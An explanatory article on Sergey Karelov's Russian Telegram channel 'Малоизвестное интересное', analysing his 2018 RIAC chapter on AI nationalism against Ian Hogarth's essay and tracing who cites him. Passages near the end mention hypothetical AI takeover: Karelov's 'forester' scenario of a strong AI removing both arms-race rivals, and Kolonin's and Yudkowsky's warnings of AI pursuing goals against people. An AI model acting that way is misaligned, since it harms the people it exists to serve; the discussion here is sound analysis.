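# Sergey Karelov's Telegram channel "Малоизвестное интересное" and its place in Russian discussion of AI

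## Who writes "Малоизвестное интересное", where does it appear and how many people read it?

Sergey Karelov, a Russian technologist, writes "Малоизвестное интересное" ("Little-Known and Interesting"), a Russian-language channel on the messaging service Telegram. He typically summarises a paper, report or essay, usually one published in English, and adds his own framing and often a forecast. He regularly covers artificial intelligence, so the channel is one way that Western writing on AI safety (research and argument about keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) can reach people who read mainly in Russian.

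### Karelov's background

In 2018 the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign-policy institute, published a working paper by Karelov and four other contributors, *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* ("International and Social Consequences of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies"; Karelov, Karlyuk and colleagues, 2018). Its notes on contributors describe Karelov as founder and chief technology officer of a company called Witology and chairman of the League of Independent IT Experts, which appears from its name to be a professional association. The notes list doctoral-level degrees for two of the other contributors but none for Karelov, whose listed credentials are all from the technology business.

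Witology was a crowdsourcing company that ran online projects in which large numbers of people proposed solutions to a client's problem. EWDN's *Russian oligarch invests in Russian crowdsourcing platform* names Karelov and Alexander Oslon as its founders and reports a $5 million investment from ONEXIM and Sputnik. The founders were to keep 50.06% of the company, with ONEXIM taking 41% and Sputnik 8.94%. If the whole $5 million went on those two stakes, the deal valued Witology at about $10 million. The company first rented an American platform, Spigit, for a pilot project with the Russian Ministry of Education, but Spigit's capacity was too limited and Witology had to build its own platform.

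Karelov's chapter in the RIAC paper is about states' competition for AI and their absorption of private AI resources. It fills 20 of the paper's 60 pages, more than any other chapter. RIAC printed 350 copies and put the full text online, with a notice that the contributors' opinions might differ from the institute's.

### Telegram, Medium and Yandex Zen

*Junk News Distribution on Telegram* (2020), a memo from the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguishes Telegram channels, which broadcast to subscribers, from groups, where many users can write to one another. It adds that Telegram encourages people to forward posts between channels. A digest can therefore reach people who don't subscribe to Karelov's channel and may not have heard of it.

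Karelov also publishes on Medium, an American blogging platform, and on Yandex Zen, a Russian one that later became Dzen. He puts a short post on Telegram and either the same text or an expanded version on the other two. On Zen he writes as "the_world_is_not_easy", and the Telegram channel's handle is most likely @theworldisnoteasy.

Because of this cross-posting, adding the platforms' figures together would overstate the total readership by an unknown amount. Someone who reads the short post on Telegram and follows a link to the long one on Medium is counted twice, once on each platform.

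### Counting the readers

Even on Telegram alone, readership can be measured in several ways. The subscriber count is the number of accounts that have joined the channel and not left. It includes people who muted the channel years ago, so it is a better measure of accumulated interest than of attention to any particular post.

Views come closer to readership. DFRLab's *What Russia reads on Telegram* (2022), a study of political channels by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, used both measures. It ranked the ten largest channels by subscribers, then worked out an engagement rate for each:

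engagement rate by reach = average views per post ÷ number of subscribers

A hypothetical channel with 50,000 subscribers and an average of 10,000 views per post would have a rate of 20%. A smaller channel with a higher rate can have more people looking at each post than a larger one whose subscribers have lost interest. However, Telegram adds views of forwarded copies to the original post's counter, so some of the counted views come from people who don't subscribe. One widely forwarded digest can raise the average even if subscribers follow the channel no more closely than before. A view also doesn't show that anyone read the post to the end.

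Forwards show how often readers pass a post on, whether in agreement, in mockery or simply as news. They matter a good deal for a channel of digests, since a single forward into a large channel may bring more new readers than months of slow subscriber growth. Bellingcat's *TGStat*, a guide to the Russian analytics service of that name, lists subscriber growth, reach and citation index as separate statistics. A rank among Russian science and technology channels would therefore mean little without its date and the statistic used.

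No dated subscriber count, average view count or category rank has been found for "Малоизвестное интересное", nor has a reliable start date or posting rate. The size of the channel's audience, and whether it is growing, cannot be established until someone records TGStat figures for two or more dates.

### Telegram's position in Russia

Russia's communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, began blocking Telegram in April 2018 and lifted the block in June 2020. Russian publishers still treated Telegram as an ordinary place to read during that time. In April 2020, while the block was formally in force, the business magazine *Profile* published a guide to science and technology channels, Dvorak (2020), *Каналы передачи знаний* ("Channels of Knowledge Transfer"). The guide described Telegram channels as a growing alternative to traditional media and social networks, and noted that a popular-science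 community was forming there. It is unconfirmed whether the guide recommended Karelov's channel.

In October 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, DFRLab noted that Russians could still use Telegram without a VPN, a tool for getting round national blocks. That may no longer be true in 2026, so the current rules need checking against recent reporting, as does any move by Karelov to another service. In August 2025 Roskomnadzor restricted voice calls on Telegram and WhatsApp, a measure that did not itself affect channels. A restriction on channels would show up sooner in views per post than in subscriber counts, because people who lose access are not automatically unsubscribed. Readers outside Russia and those using VPNs would make the fall in views smaller.

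## How does Karelov turn English-language research into a Russian post?

Karelov's Medium blog has the same title as the Telegram channel. In its subtitle, he promises "substantive stories, analysis and annotations" on where science, technology, business and society meet. The subtitle appears in a footnote to his 2018 chapter for RIAC, where he cites one of his own posts: "Сбылось предсказание Станислава Лема о коллективном интеллекте роя роботов" ("Stanisław Lem's Prediction About the Collective Intelligence of a Robot Swarm Has Come True"). In the headline, Karelov ties a result to Lem, a Polish science-fiction writer whom Russian readers know well, without naming a paper or a laboratory.

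One headline isn't enough to establish the channel's usual format, and no dated Telegram post on AI risk has turned up to compare with the English paper behind it. No named critic of the channel's accuracy or tone has turned up either. The best evidence of how Karelov handles English sources is therefore the RIAC chapter, "ИИ-национализм и ИИ-национализация" ("AI Nationalism and AI Nationalisation"). It is much longer than a Telegram post and RIAC's editors worked on it, so his ordinary digests may be looser.

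### Forecast first, sources afterwards

About 60 of the chapter's 64 footnotes lead to English-language material, mostly US government documents, think-tank reports and defence journalism. The exceptions are two Chinese government pages, a book from Moscow University's press and the post about Lem.

Karelov opens by claiming that 2018 was a turning point. Until then, he writes, public discussion of AI had centred on lost jobs, the law and ethics of driverless cars, cybersecurity and a possible revolt of the machines. Those worries faded as politicians and soldiers noticed two trends. Under AI nationalism, a country's AI strategy puts national economic and military interests ahead of international cooperation, open platforms and the free movement of talent. Under AI nationalisation, the state and private companies pool their resources, and the state redirects the companies' goals towards geopolitical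 and military advantage.

Karelov forecasts by the second page that AI may stop globalisation and that China's way of combining business and the state will probably prevail worldwide. The first footnote comes on the third page, so anyone who stops reading before then sees none of his evidence.

Karelov writes conversationally, with many allusions for a reader educated in Russia. He calls 2018 "the year of the great AI turn", after Stalin's name for 1929, the year of mass collectivisation. He twice quotes Jack London's hero Smoke Bellew as saying that nobody has lost until somebody has won. He refers to China's acquisition of foreign technology with the capitalised pronoun "IT", writing that China's strategy is to keep doing "IT" and America's is to stop China doing "IT". He also mentions his own career, introducing the investor Kai-Fu Lee as a former colleague at Silicon Graphics.

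Some of this is just good popular writing, but the Stalin allusion also makes a change of policy sound like a coercive upheaval before Karelov has offered any evidence of coercion. The English version of the chapter, the Russian International Affairs Council's *AI Nationalism and AI Nationalization Are ahead*, calls 2018 "The Year of the Great AI Watershed", which lacks that connotation.

Karelov's explanation of the Chinese military term *shashoujian* shows his method at its best. The term refers to a weapon that lets a weaker side disable a stronger one by striking where it is most vulnerable. Karelov gives the Chinese characters, explains that English writers translate the word as "trump card" or "assassin's mace", jokes that President Trump has nothing to do with it, and compares the weapon to David's sling. His modern example is a swarm of tiny drones putting an aircraft carrier out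 of action. A reader with no Chinese and no military background can follow every step, and the footnotes lead to the English articles he used.

### What the chapter takes from Hogarth

In his June 2018 essay *AI Nationalism*, the technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that "continued rapid progress in machine learning" would drive a new kind of geopolitics, which he named "AI nationalism". Karelov brought the idea to Russian readers in his chapter, published later that year.

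Karelov credits the essay and puts its definition of AI nationalism in quotation marks, but the words inside them aren't Hogarth's. Karelov's Russian version defines it as "a new kind of geopolitics gaining strength in developed countries" because of AI's rapid progress in recent years. Hogarth was forecasting what would happen if progress continued, while Karelov describes something already happening. Karelov also added the restriction to developed countries. The distortion is moderate, since Hogarth says elsewhere in the essay that a race has begun, but a Russian reader can't tell that the original thesis was a prediction. The Russian International Affairs Council dropped the quotation marks in its English version and restored "continued rapid progress in machine learning", which suggests that a translator or editor went back to the essay.

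The chapter draws on Hogarth more than its single footnote indicates. Directly after the definition, Karelov closely follows a sentence in Hogarth's summary when he writes that AI creates instability at the national and international levels and forces governments to act. Over the next three pages, he adds that AI could become a key element of state policy, and that governments will protect "national champions" and restrict takeovers and the movement of talent. The same summary contains close counterparts to all of these points. Karelov doesn't credit Hogarth for them, so they read as Karelov's own analysis.

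Hogarth had also discussed nationalisation. He listed nine things a government could do to advance its interests in AI, ordered roughly by how often governments had done them over the previous decade, with funding research first and "Nationalise key domestic AI companies" last. He expected more activity towards the bottom of the list. His main example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014 for £400 million, and he asked whether Britain should buy it back and make it independent.

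Karelov uses "nationalisation" more broadly than Hogarth, for whom it means taking a company into public ownership. Karelov's AI nationalisation doesn't require a change of owner, because he bases the idea on China's "military-civil fusion", a policy of combining private and state resources for both civilian and military ends. Karelov added this broader meaning, though Hogarth had already described how closely Chinese technology companies were tied to national policy. It also makes the trend much easier to find, since a large defence contract could count as a step towards AI nationalisation in Karelov's sense but not in Hogarth's.

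Karelov's account of why AI is destabilising is also much more military than Hogarth's. Hogarth's essay gives three reasons. Commercial AI will create vast businesses and destroy millions of jobs, military AI will allow new kinds of warfare, and more general AI will speed up science and technology. He thinks the last might matter most, and imagines a country using AI to build the first workable fusion reactor. Karelov also gives three reasons, which he describes as one economic and two military. He keeps AI's general usefulness across the economy and the prospect of new weapons and better command systems, but replaces faster science with the possibility that AI could let one side win the nuclear stand-off by shooting first.

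### Colonies, gold and the exception for Russia

Karelov may have coined the label "AI neo-colonialism", but the idea comes from Hogarth's essay. Hogarth quotes Kai-Fu Lee's argument that most countries will be unable to tax the American and Chinese companies that profit from AI, and will come to depend on the US or China for welfare subsidies. Hogarth calls this "a new kind of colonialism". He also cites Zimbabwe, which agreed to send a database of its citizens' faces to a Chinese company in return for facial-recognition technology.

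Karelov writes that colonial powers, which once took gold and silver, will now take the big data that trains their AI. He lists France, Germany, India and South Korea among the future colonies because he thinks every country except the United States and China has already fallen behind. He says Europeans who hope to combine their "small drops of brilliance" are daydreaming.

Hogarth was much less fatalistic. He estimated that perhaps 700 people in the world could contribute to the leading edge of AI research, and thought that smaller countries with a good share of them, notably Britain and Canada, could do far better than their size suggested. He also argued that computing was expensive for companies but still cheap compared with a government's budget. Karelov leaves out both arguments, so his European readers' prospects look settled, although his source presents them as open.

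Karelov makes an exception for Russia. Citing Michael Horowitz's article in *Foreign Policy*, he describes it as a "special outsider" that might compete for leadership in military AI. Karelov himself adds that Russia has a tradition of asymmetric responses and a scientific inheritance from the Soviet Union, and that it might combine AI with hypersonic weapons or electronic jamming. This part of the chapter is written most directly for its Russian audience, and he admits that the question needs separate expert analysis.

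### Expectations, entanglement and a missing "should"

Karelov qualifies the military claims when he introduces them. He writes that the three factors that make AI look like a route to supremacy are largely hypothetical and based on extrapolation from current progress. So far they are only the expectations of soldiers and politicians. He also notes that nobody has proved the idea about nuclear deterrence, although many in the military take it seriously.

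He then turns to Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Karelov uses it to show how seriously the United States and China take the prospect of a military "singularity", a sudden transformation of warfare. He praises its logic and its 334 American and Chinese sources but doesn't explain its argument in that passage. A long bibliography is fair evidence that the two governments are paying attention, but it does little to show whether their expectations are right, which he has just questioned himself. He relies more on Kania's other writing later, particularly in the pages on *shashoujian*.

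Karelov takes the idea of technological entanglement from a 2018 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. He defines it as the close interweaving of international companies' interests and resources as they develop technologies with both civilian and military uses. His example is the United States, where private companies drive progress in AI and some of them run laboratories in China. Chinese investors own stakes in Silicon Valley firms, and thousands of Chinese students attend the best American universities. Under these conditions, he argues, a country can hardly keep its technology to itself, and the fear of leaks feeds AI nationalism.

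Hogarth had considered the same cross-border ties and reached a milder conclusion. He quotes the researcher Jeff Ding on their "positive-sum aspects", with figures for growing investment in both directions, and concedes that viewing things too narrowly through states is a weakness. He still expects national interests to win, and Karelov repeats that expectation without mentioning the concession.

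To sum up the entanglement problem, Karelov turns to an article by Robert Atkinson, president of an American technology-policy institute. According to the Russian text, the United States now has only one important goal in trade and technology policy, which is to end China's unfair practices. In the Russian International Affairs Council's English version, the US government "should have" that goal. The Russian text omits the "should", so Atkinson's advice to Washington reads as a report of what Washington is doing. This small slip makes American policy look more unified and more hostile than the source supports.

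### Where the claims outrun the evidence

Karelov expects everyone else to copy China because it appears to have succeeded, so whether China had caught up with the United States by 2018 is central to the chapter. He reports the contrary evidence fairly, reproducing the calculation behind an index from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that gave China 17 points and the United States 33. He then sets the index aside in favour of studies for a commission of the US Congress, which found the two countries roughly level, on the grounds that these studies included military factors.

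The three military factors he lists don't support that conclusion very well. China gives autonomous systems and AI top priority in its long-term weapons strategy, aims to overtake the US military by skipping stages of development, and intends to use AI to improve its *shashoujian* weapons. These are all plans, and a country with ambitious plans can still be well behind. The commission's ranking also dates from March 2017, and its explanatory note uses ordinary indicators such as market share, research funding, patents and publications. Parity may have been a reasonable judgement, but the chapter doesn't give good grounds for preferring it.

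Karelov also overstates how widespread AI nationalism was. After studying the strategies of more than 20 countries, he writes that both trends are clearly visible in all of them, but three pages later he names only five countries that had declared support for AI nationalism in some form: China, the United States, India, Britain and France. Britain is an odd choice, because his evidence for it is a new defence laboratory and a hope of joining American military programmes, while Hogarth had complained that summer that the British government would do nothing if a foreign giant bid for the country's best AI companies.

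Karelov gets the order of events wrong in his account of Google's quarrel with the Pentagon. After about 4,000 employees signed a petition, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to classify images from military drones. Karelov writes that others in the industry then hurried to Google's aid, first with a pledge in July against building lethal autonomous weapons and then, in August, with a letter to the United Nations from 116 signatories. But his own footnotes date the letter to August 2017, before the petition, so it can't have been a response to it.

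The chapter's closing argument relies heavily on Sandro Gaycken, whom Karelov describes as a senior adviser to NATO. Gaycken called Silicon Valley's developers "naive hippies" and said the CIA should make them understand the threat. Karelov takes this and two more of Gaycken's remarks from a single *Wired* article, then asks whether American specialists might one day work where the military tells them to, as in Stalin's *sharashki*, the prison laboratories for scientists. He writes that democracy ends wherever the state declares a high level of threat to national security. This is Karelov's political opinion, and a provocative adviser's remarks are weak support for it.

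### Two endings for the arms race

Hogarth uses "arms race" mostly to mean competition in general, with weapons a smaller part of it, while Karelov uses it to mean weapons. He expects the race to become self-sustaining and continue for a long time even if AI falls short of expectations. He describes two ways it could end.

Karelov sees two possible outcomes. One is a great war, after which people will fight the next war with sticks and stones. He calls the other the "AI Singularity" or the "arrival of the forester". The second name comes from a Russian joke in which two armed bands keep driving each other out of a wood until the forester turns up and throws them both out. In Karelov's version, the arms race speeds up AI until it produces a "strong" AI, one with general abilities at least equal to an adult human's, and this AI removes both rivals because it doesn't need them. He considers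 the war far more likely but doesn't rule out the forester.

This is the closest the chapter comes to AI safety. The mechanism comes partly from Hogarth, who warns that an arms race could shorten the time to artificial general intelligence (strong AI). Karelov adds the disaster, but he doesn't explain why a strong AI would want anyone out of the way or what might prevent it, and he gives no argument for ranking the war ahead of this disaster. It isn't clear whether the forester kills everybody or only ends the power of the two states. The joke makes the idea memorable, but a reader could easily take it as only a joke. The Russian International Affairs Council left the forester out of the English version and changed the great war to "World War III".

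Karelov conveys the danger Hogarth described but leaves out all his proposed remedies in both languages. Hogarth wrote that faster progress made it more important to invest immediately in research that reduces AI's risks. He wanted AI to become a global public good, run by a non-profit organisation somewhere between Wikipedia and the United Nations, and he called for something like the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control. He thought it naive to expect this soon, but it was the aim of the essay.

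According to the unsigned introduction to the paper by Karelov and colleagues, popular culture has made AI look like a Pandora's box, and fears of an apocalypse are groundless. Nineteen pages later, Karelov predicts either a ruinous war or removal by a machine. The introduction is closer to Karelov's view on the arms race, which it treats as a real danger, with military AI still in a "grey zone" of international law.

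## Who cites the channel, and did it bring Western AI-safety ideas to Russian readers?

At least two articles by Russian academics cite Karelov by name, and one credits his Telegram channel with reporting a psychology experiment. Only one of the citations concerns a danger from AI, and the academics took that material from a magazine. No dated forward of his posts by another Telegram channel has been found, nor has any think-tank report that cites his channel. RIAC published Karelov in 2018, so it valued his work, but that doesn't mean its analysts relied on his digests.

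### A remark about nuclear deterrence

In 2019 Tatiana Gurova quoted a remark by Karelov in *Expert*, a Russian business magazine. Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov (2020) repeated it in *Искусственный интеллект как проблема культуры* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Cultural Problem"), in the journal *Observatory of Culture*. The first two work at the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow, and Posashkov is a dean at the Financial University. They introduce Karelov as a well-known expert and don't mention the channel.

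In the quoted passage, Karelov says that AI changes the main paradigm of nuclear deterrence. Two countries that can already destroy each other ten thousand times over gain nothing from better weapons. Command systems are therefore gradually moving towards "AI against AI", because AI is faster. Since the Cuban missile crisis, the two sides have relied on a hotline that lets two people talk quickly. Karelov says two AI systems might instead talk sixty million times, asking and answering two billion clarifying questions.

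Akhromeeva and colleagues conclude that experts are ready to leave the most important decisions to machines. They warn that once a computer error can decide the fate of the world, the end is only a matter of time. They cite in support an essay by Stanisław Lem, who wrote that unbelievably fast systems make mistakes unbelievably fast.

The three academics' warning is reasonable, but they read too much into the quotation. Karelov describes a change he thinks is under way, but he doesn't recommend it. The billions of clarifying questions he mentions could even be a reason to expect fewer misunderstandings. He also sounds surer here than in his 2018 chapter, where he admitted that nobody had proved AI would upset deterrence. Neither he nor the academics give a source for the claim that command systems are already making this change.

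### Three borrowings in one article

*Cognitive Dimension of Security* (Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh, 2022) relies much more on Karelov's writing. Kirill Koktysh is an associate professor of political theory at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university, and Anna Renard-Koktysh was a doctoral candidate in his department. They first published the article in Russian in 2021, as *Когнитивное измерение безопасности*. Both versions contain the same three borrowings from Karelov, so the English one isn't an independent citation.

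The authors argue that social-media algorithms have left whole societies open to outside control, a weakness they call "cognitive vulnerability". They interpret the 2020 Belarusian protests as the work of a crowd that outsiders directed through its smartphones. They also admire China's 2021 decision to put recommendation algorithms under the Communist Party's control.

On 28 June 2021 Karelov published an essay on Yandex Zen, "О больших переменах в обществах, государствах и личностях" ("On Big Changes in Societies, States and Individuals"). Online life grew enormously during the pandemic, and Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh cite the essay for the claim that social status in this new reality depends on likes and followers instead of money and power.

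The citation is good evidence that two political theorists read Karelov and thought his point worth crediting. It's weak evidence that he is right, because they give no survey or other measurement of status. The figures beside it come from a study that the theorists cite directly. Researchers at Cambridge and New York University analysed 2.7 million tweets and Facebook posts and found that users were more likely to repost attacks on political opponents than simple expressions of emotion or moral indignation. This finding doesn't show who has status. In the next paragraph, the theorists also write that followers easily convert into money, influence and power. If so, likes are a new way of getting the old kinds of status and haven't replaced them.

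A few pages later, the authors mention the Telegram channel itself, writing that Karelov reported the "sensational results" of PEACH, a five-year project by universities in Switzerland and the United States. The researchers built a smartphone app with a chatbot coach, a diary for tracking progress towards individual goals, and reminders. According to the article, the personalities of the 1,523 volunteers changed "beyond recognition" within three months, and their relatives, friends and partners confirmed it.

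Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh cite the researchers' paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* alongside Karelov, but even their own description of the experiment doesn't support their conclusions. They write that the experiment proved personalities can be changed on a mass scale, up to "the most daring eugenic fantasies", and that it amounts to a method for "cognitive sabotage" anywhere in the world. The volunteers had chosen to use the app and were working towards their own goals, so the experiment doesn't show that a foreign government could use an app to reprogram people without their consent.

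It isn't clear how much of this exaggeration came from Karelov. The footnote links to the whole channel, not a particular post, and gives no date, so a reader can't easily compare his digest with the authors' retelling. It does confirm that the channel's handle is @theworldisnoteasy.

The authors draw most heavily on an essay on Karelov's Medium blog, in which he describes a "triple cultural fracture": the arrival of a culture of surveillance, a culture of post-truth and a cancel culture. They cite the essay three times, take a description of cancel culture from it word for word, and use his three cultures to organise the opening of a long section. Their abstract covers the same topics in the same order, from the loss of privacy to fake news to cancel culture. They present the comparison with the sophists of ancient Greece, which fills most of the rest of the section, as their own.

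The essay probably also led Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh to an English source. The essay's title mentions a 4,400% rise in the number of girls "aspiring to become men". They consulted the essay on 7 November 2021 and, four days later, a blog post by the American biologist Jerry Coyne, which they cite in connection with the same figure, for Britain between 2008 and 2018. They don't give the number of girls at the start of the period, so readers can't tell how many people were involved.

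The article cites Karelov only in footnotes, not in its list of references. Citation databases usually work from such lists, so they would probably miss these citations. Other Russian scholars may well cite the channel in footnotes that the databases also miss.

### Who had the ideas first?

None of the three borrowings in the MGIMO article is about AI safety. Showing that Karelov introduced an idea from that field to Russian readers would require a dated post about it and a search for anyone who had presented it to them earlier.

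No dated post from the channel has turned up on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future) or on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Nor has one turned up on the field's best-known figures, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. The earliest dated text in which Karelov comes close to these subjects is his 2018 chapter for the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), with its joke about the forester.

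The opening chapter of the paper by Karelov and colleagues, written by D. R. Sheftelovich, contains a plainer version of the argument than Karelov's later part. Sheftelovich explains that researchers worry more about people setting the wrong goal for a strong AI that has large computing and material resources and takes no account of human interests than about an AI deciding to destroy humanity, which is how he says films and novels typically misrepresent the danger. He cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for this and says the book offers possible solutions. He cites Yudkowsky only on the term "artificial general intelligence".

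Anton Kolonin, who wrote the next chapter, thinks the goals could instead go wrong because a system chooses its own. He writes that even an industrial or household machine with some autonomy might set itself goals that conflict with people's, and that it would be better placed than people to achieve them because it works faster, processes more information and predicts better. He regrets that researchers haven't fully studied or recognised the scale of this threat.

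But Kolonin also considers strong AI a natural stage of evolution and expects it to save humanity in the very long run, because only non-biological forms of information could outlast the Solar System. His footnotes also cite a sceptical 2016 essay, "AI Safety Research: A Road to Nowhere". Together, Sheftelovich and Kolonin gave Russian readers two explanations of why an AI might do harm, a book to read and a dissenting view, none of which appears in Karelov's forester joke a couple of pages later.

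Russian speakers were also discussing AI safety in person that year. *Building AI Safely* is an English translation of an interview from a LessWrong meetup at ITMO University in St Petersburg. LessWrong is an English-language forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's writing. The interviewer represented a Russian society for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The speaker was a developer who had left physics to work on AI infrastructure. They talked before a summer school on AI alignment opened in Prague on 2 August 2018. Kolonin's RIAC paper came out at least a month later, since it cites a newspaper article of 2 September.

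The recording later went up on VKontakte, a Russian social network. It isn't known how many people came to the meetup or watched the recording, and some of them may have read Karelov. But the group took its name from LessWrong, so it probably didn't need him to learn about Yudkowsky.

Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on existential risk, and the site lesswrong.ru may have made such work available in Russian even earlier, but the dates of their translations still need checking. Karelov was first only if he posted about it before the St Petersburg interview and any such translations. He could have done so, since he may have covered subjects on Telegram that he left out of the RIAC chapter, but nothing found so far supports this.

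### Who reached more people?

It is more plausible that Karelov popularized Western AI-safety ideas among Russian readers than that he was the first to introduce them. He writes for a general audience, and someone who would never go to a LessWrong meetup might easily see one of his digests in a forwarded post. But without view counts, nobody can compare his reach on AI risk with that of other Russian-language sources.

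Russian readers had plenty of other sources for Western AI-safety ideas. Akhromeeva and colleagues cite the Russian translation of *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark's book about living with AI, which a Moscow publisher brought out in 2019. They also took a conversation between Tegmark and the historian Yuval Noah Harari directly from the English-language website of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with existential risk. In their summary, Tegmark and Harari thought people should worry less about a strong AI that learns to manipulate them than about a primitive one, which nuclear powers could use against each other in a hybrid war, wrecking the economy, politics and human life. The three academics quoted Karelov as an expert on weapons, but they didn't depend on him for this argument.

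Western AI-safety ideas also reached Russian readers through journalists. In 2023 Sergei Nemalevich of Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government, interviewed the American computer scientist Scott Aaronson about where AI was heading. The editors of the science publication T-invariant described Aaronson as a specialist in AI security and recommended the interview to people "who have not yet realized how serious things are", in a notice headed *Where is artificial intelligence taking us?*

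News sites also pick up warnings directly from American media. ForkLog, which has a Russian edition, took Yudkowsky's words in *AI Expert Warns of Superintelligent AI Threats* from the podcast *Hard Fork*. He had said that something very powerful and indifferent to you will generally destroy you, on purpose or as a side effect.

Russian speakers on Telegram who specialise in AI safety go further into the subject. They have explained Nate Soares's view that most safety researchers choose problems they can see how to solve and neglect the fundamental ones. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. His main example of a neglected problem is the "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in how widely an AI system can apply what it has learned. Safety methods that worked before the jump might fail after it.

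These specialists send beginners to a reading list by Pavel Komarovsky, who writes the Telegram channel RationalAnswer, and pass on invitations to international research programmes. They also announced an online conference for January 2025 where members of a reading group and a training group would present their first projects. They probably reach fewer people than a general-interest channel can, but they give interested readers something to do next, which a digest usually doesn't.

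### Did he change what others wrote or decided?

Karelov affected what at least two people wrote. Koktysh and Renard-Koktysh took a three-part account of modern culture from him and credited his channel with news of an experiment that became central to their argument. In the PEACH case, American and Swiss psychologists published a paper in English, Karelov reported it in Russian on Telegram, the two Moscow academics built on it in a Russian journal, and their article was then translated into English. Their conclusions went well beyond the original paper's subject, an app for willing volunteers.

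No comparable case is known for an AI-safety idea. The closest is the article by Akhromeeva and colleagues, who used Karelov's remark in a warning about annihilation by mistake. But they also had Lem's essay, which makes the central point about speed and error more clearly than Karelov did, so they could have given much the same warning without him. A Russian author saying they first encountered Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's argument in a Karelov digest would be better evidence.

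There is even less evidence that Karelov influenced decisions. No law, government strategy, company policy or research programme is known to have drawn on the channel. The MGIMO authors do recommend policies, and their praise for China's "nationalization of algorithms" closely resembles the AI nationalisation that Karelov described in 2018. But they don't cite his RIAC chapter, and they support that part of the article with Chinese regulations and press reports from 2021. They readily credit Karelov elsewhere, so they probably got the idea from following news from China.
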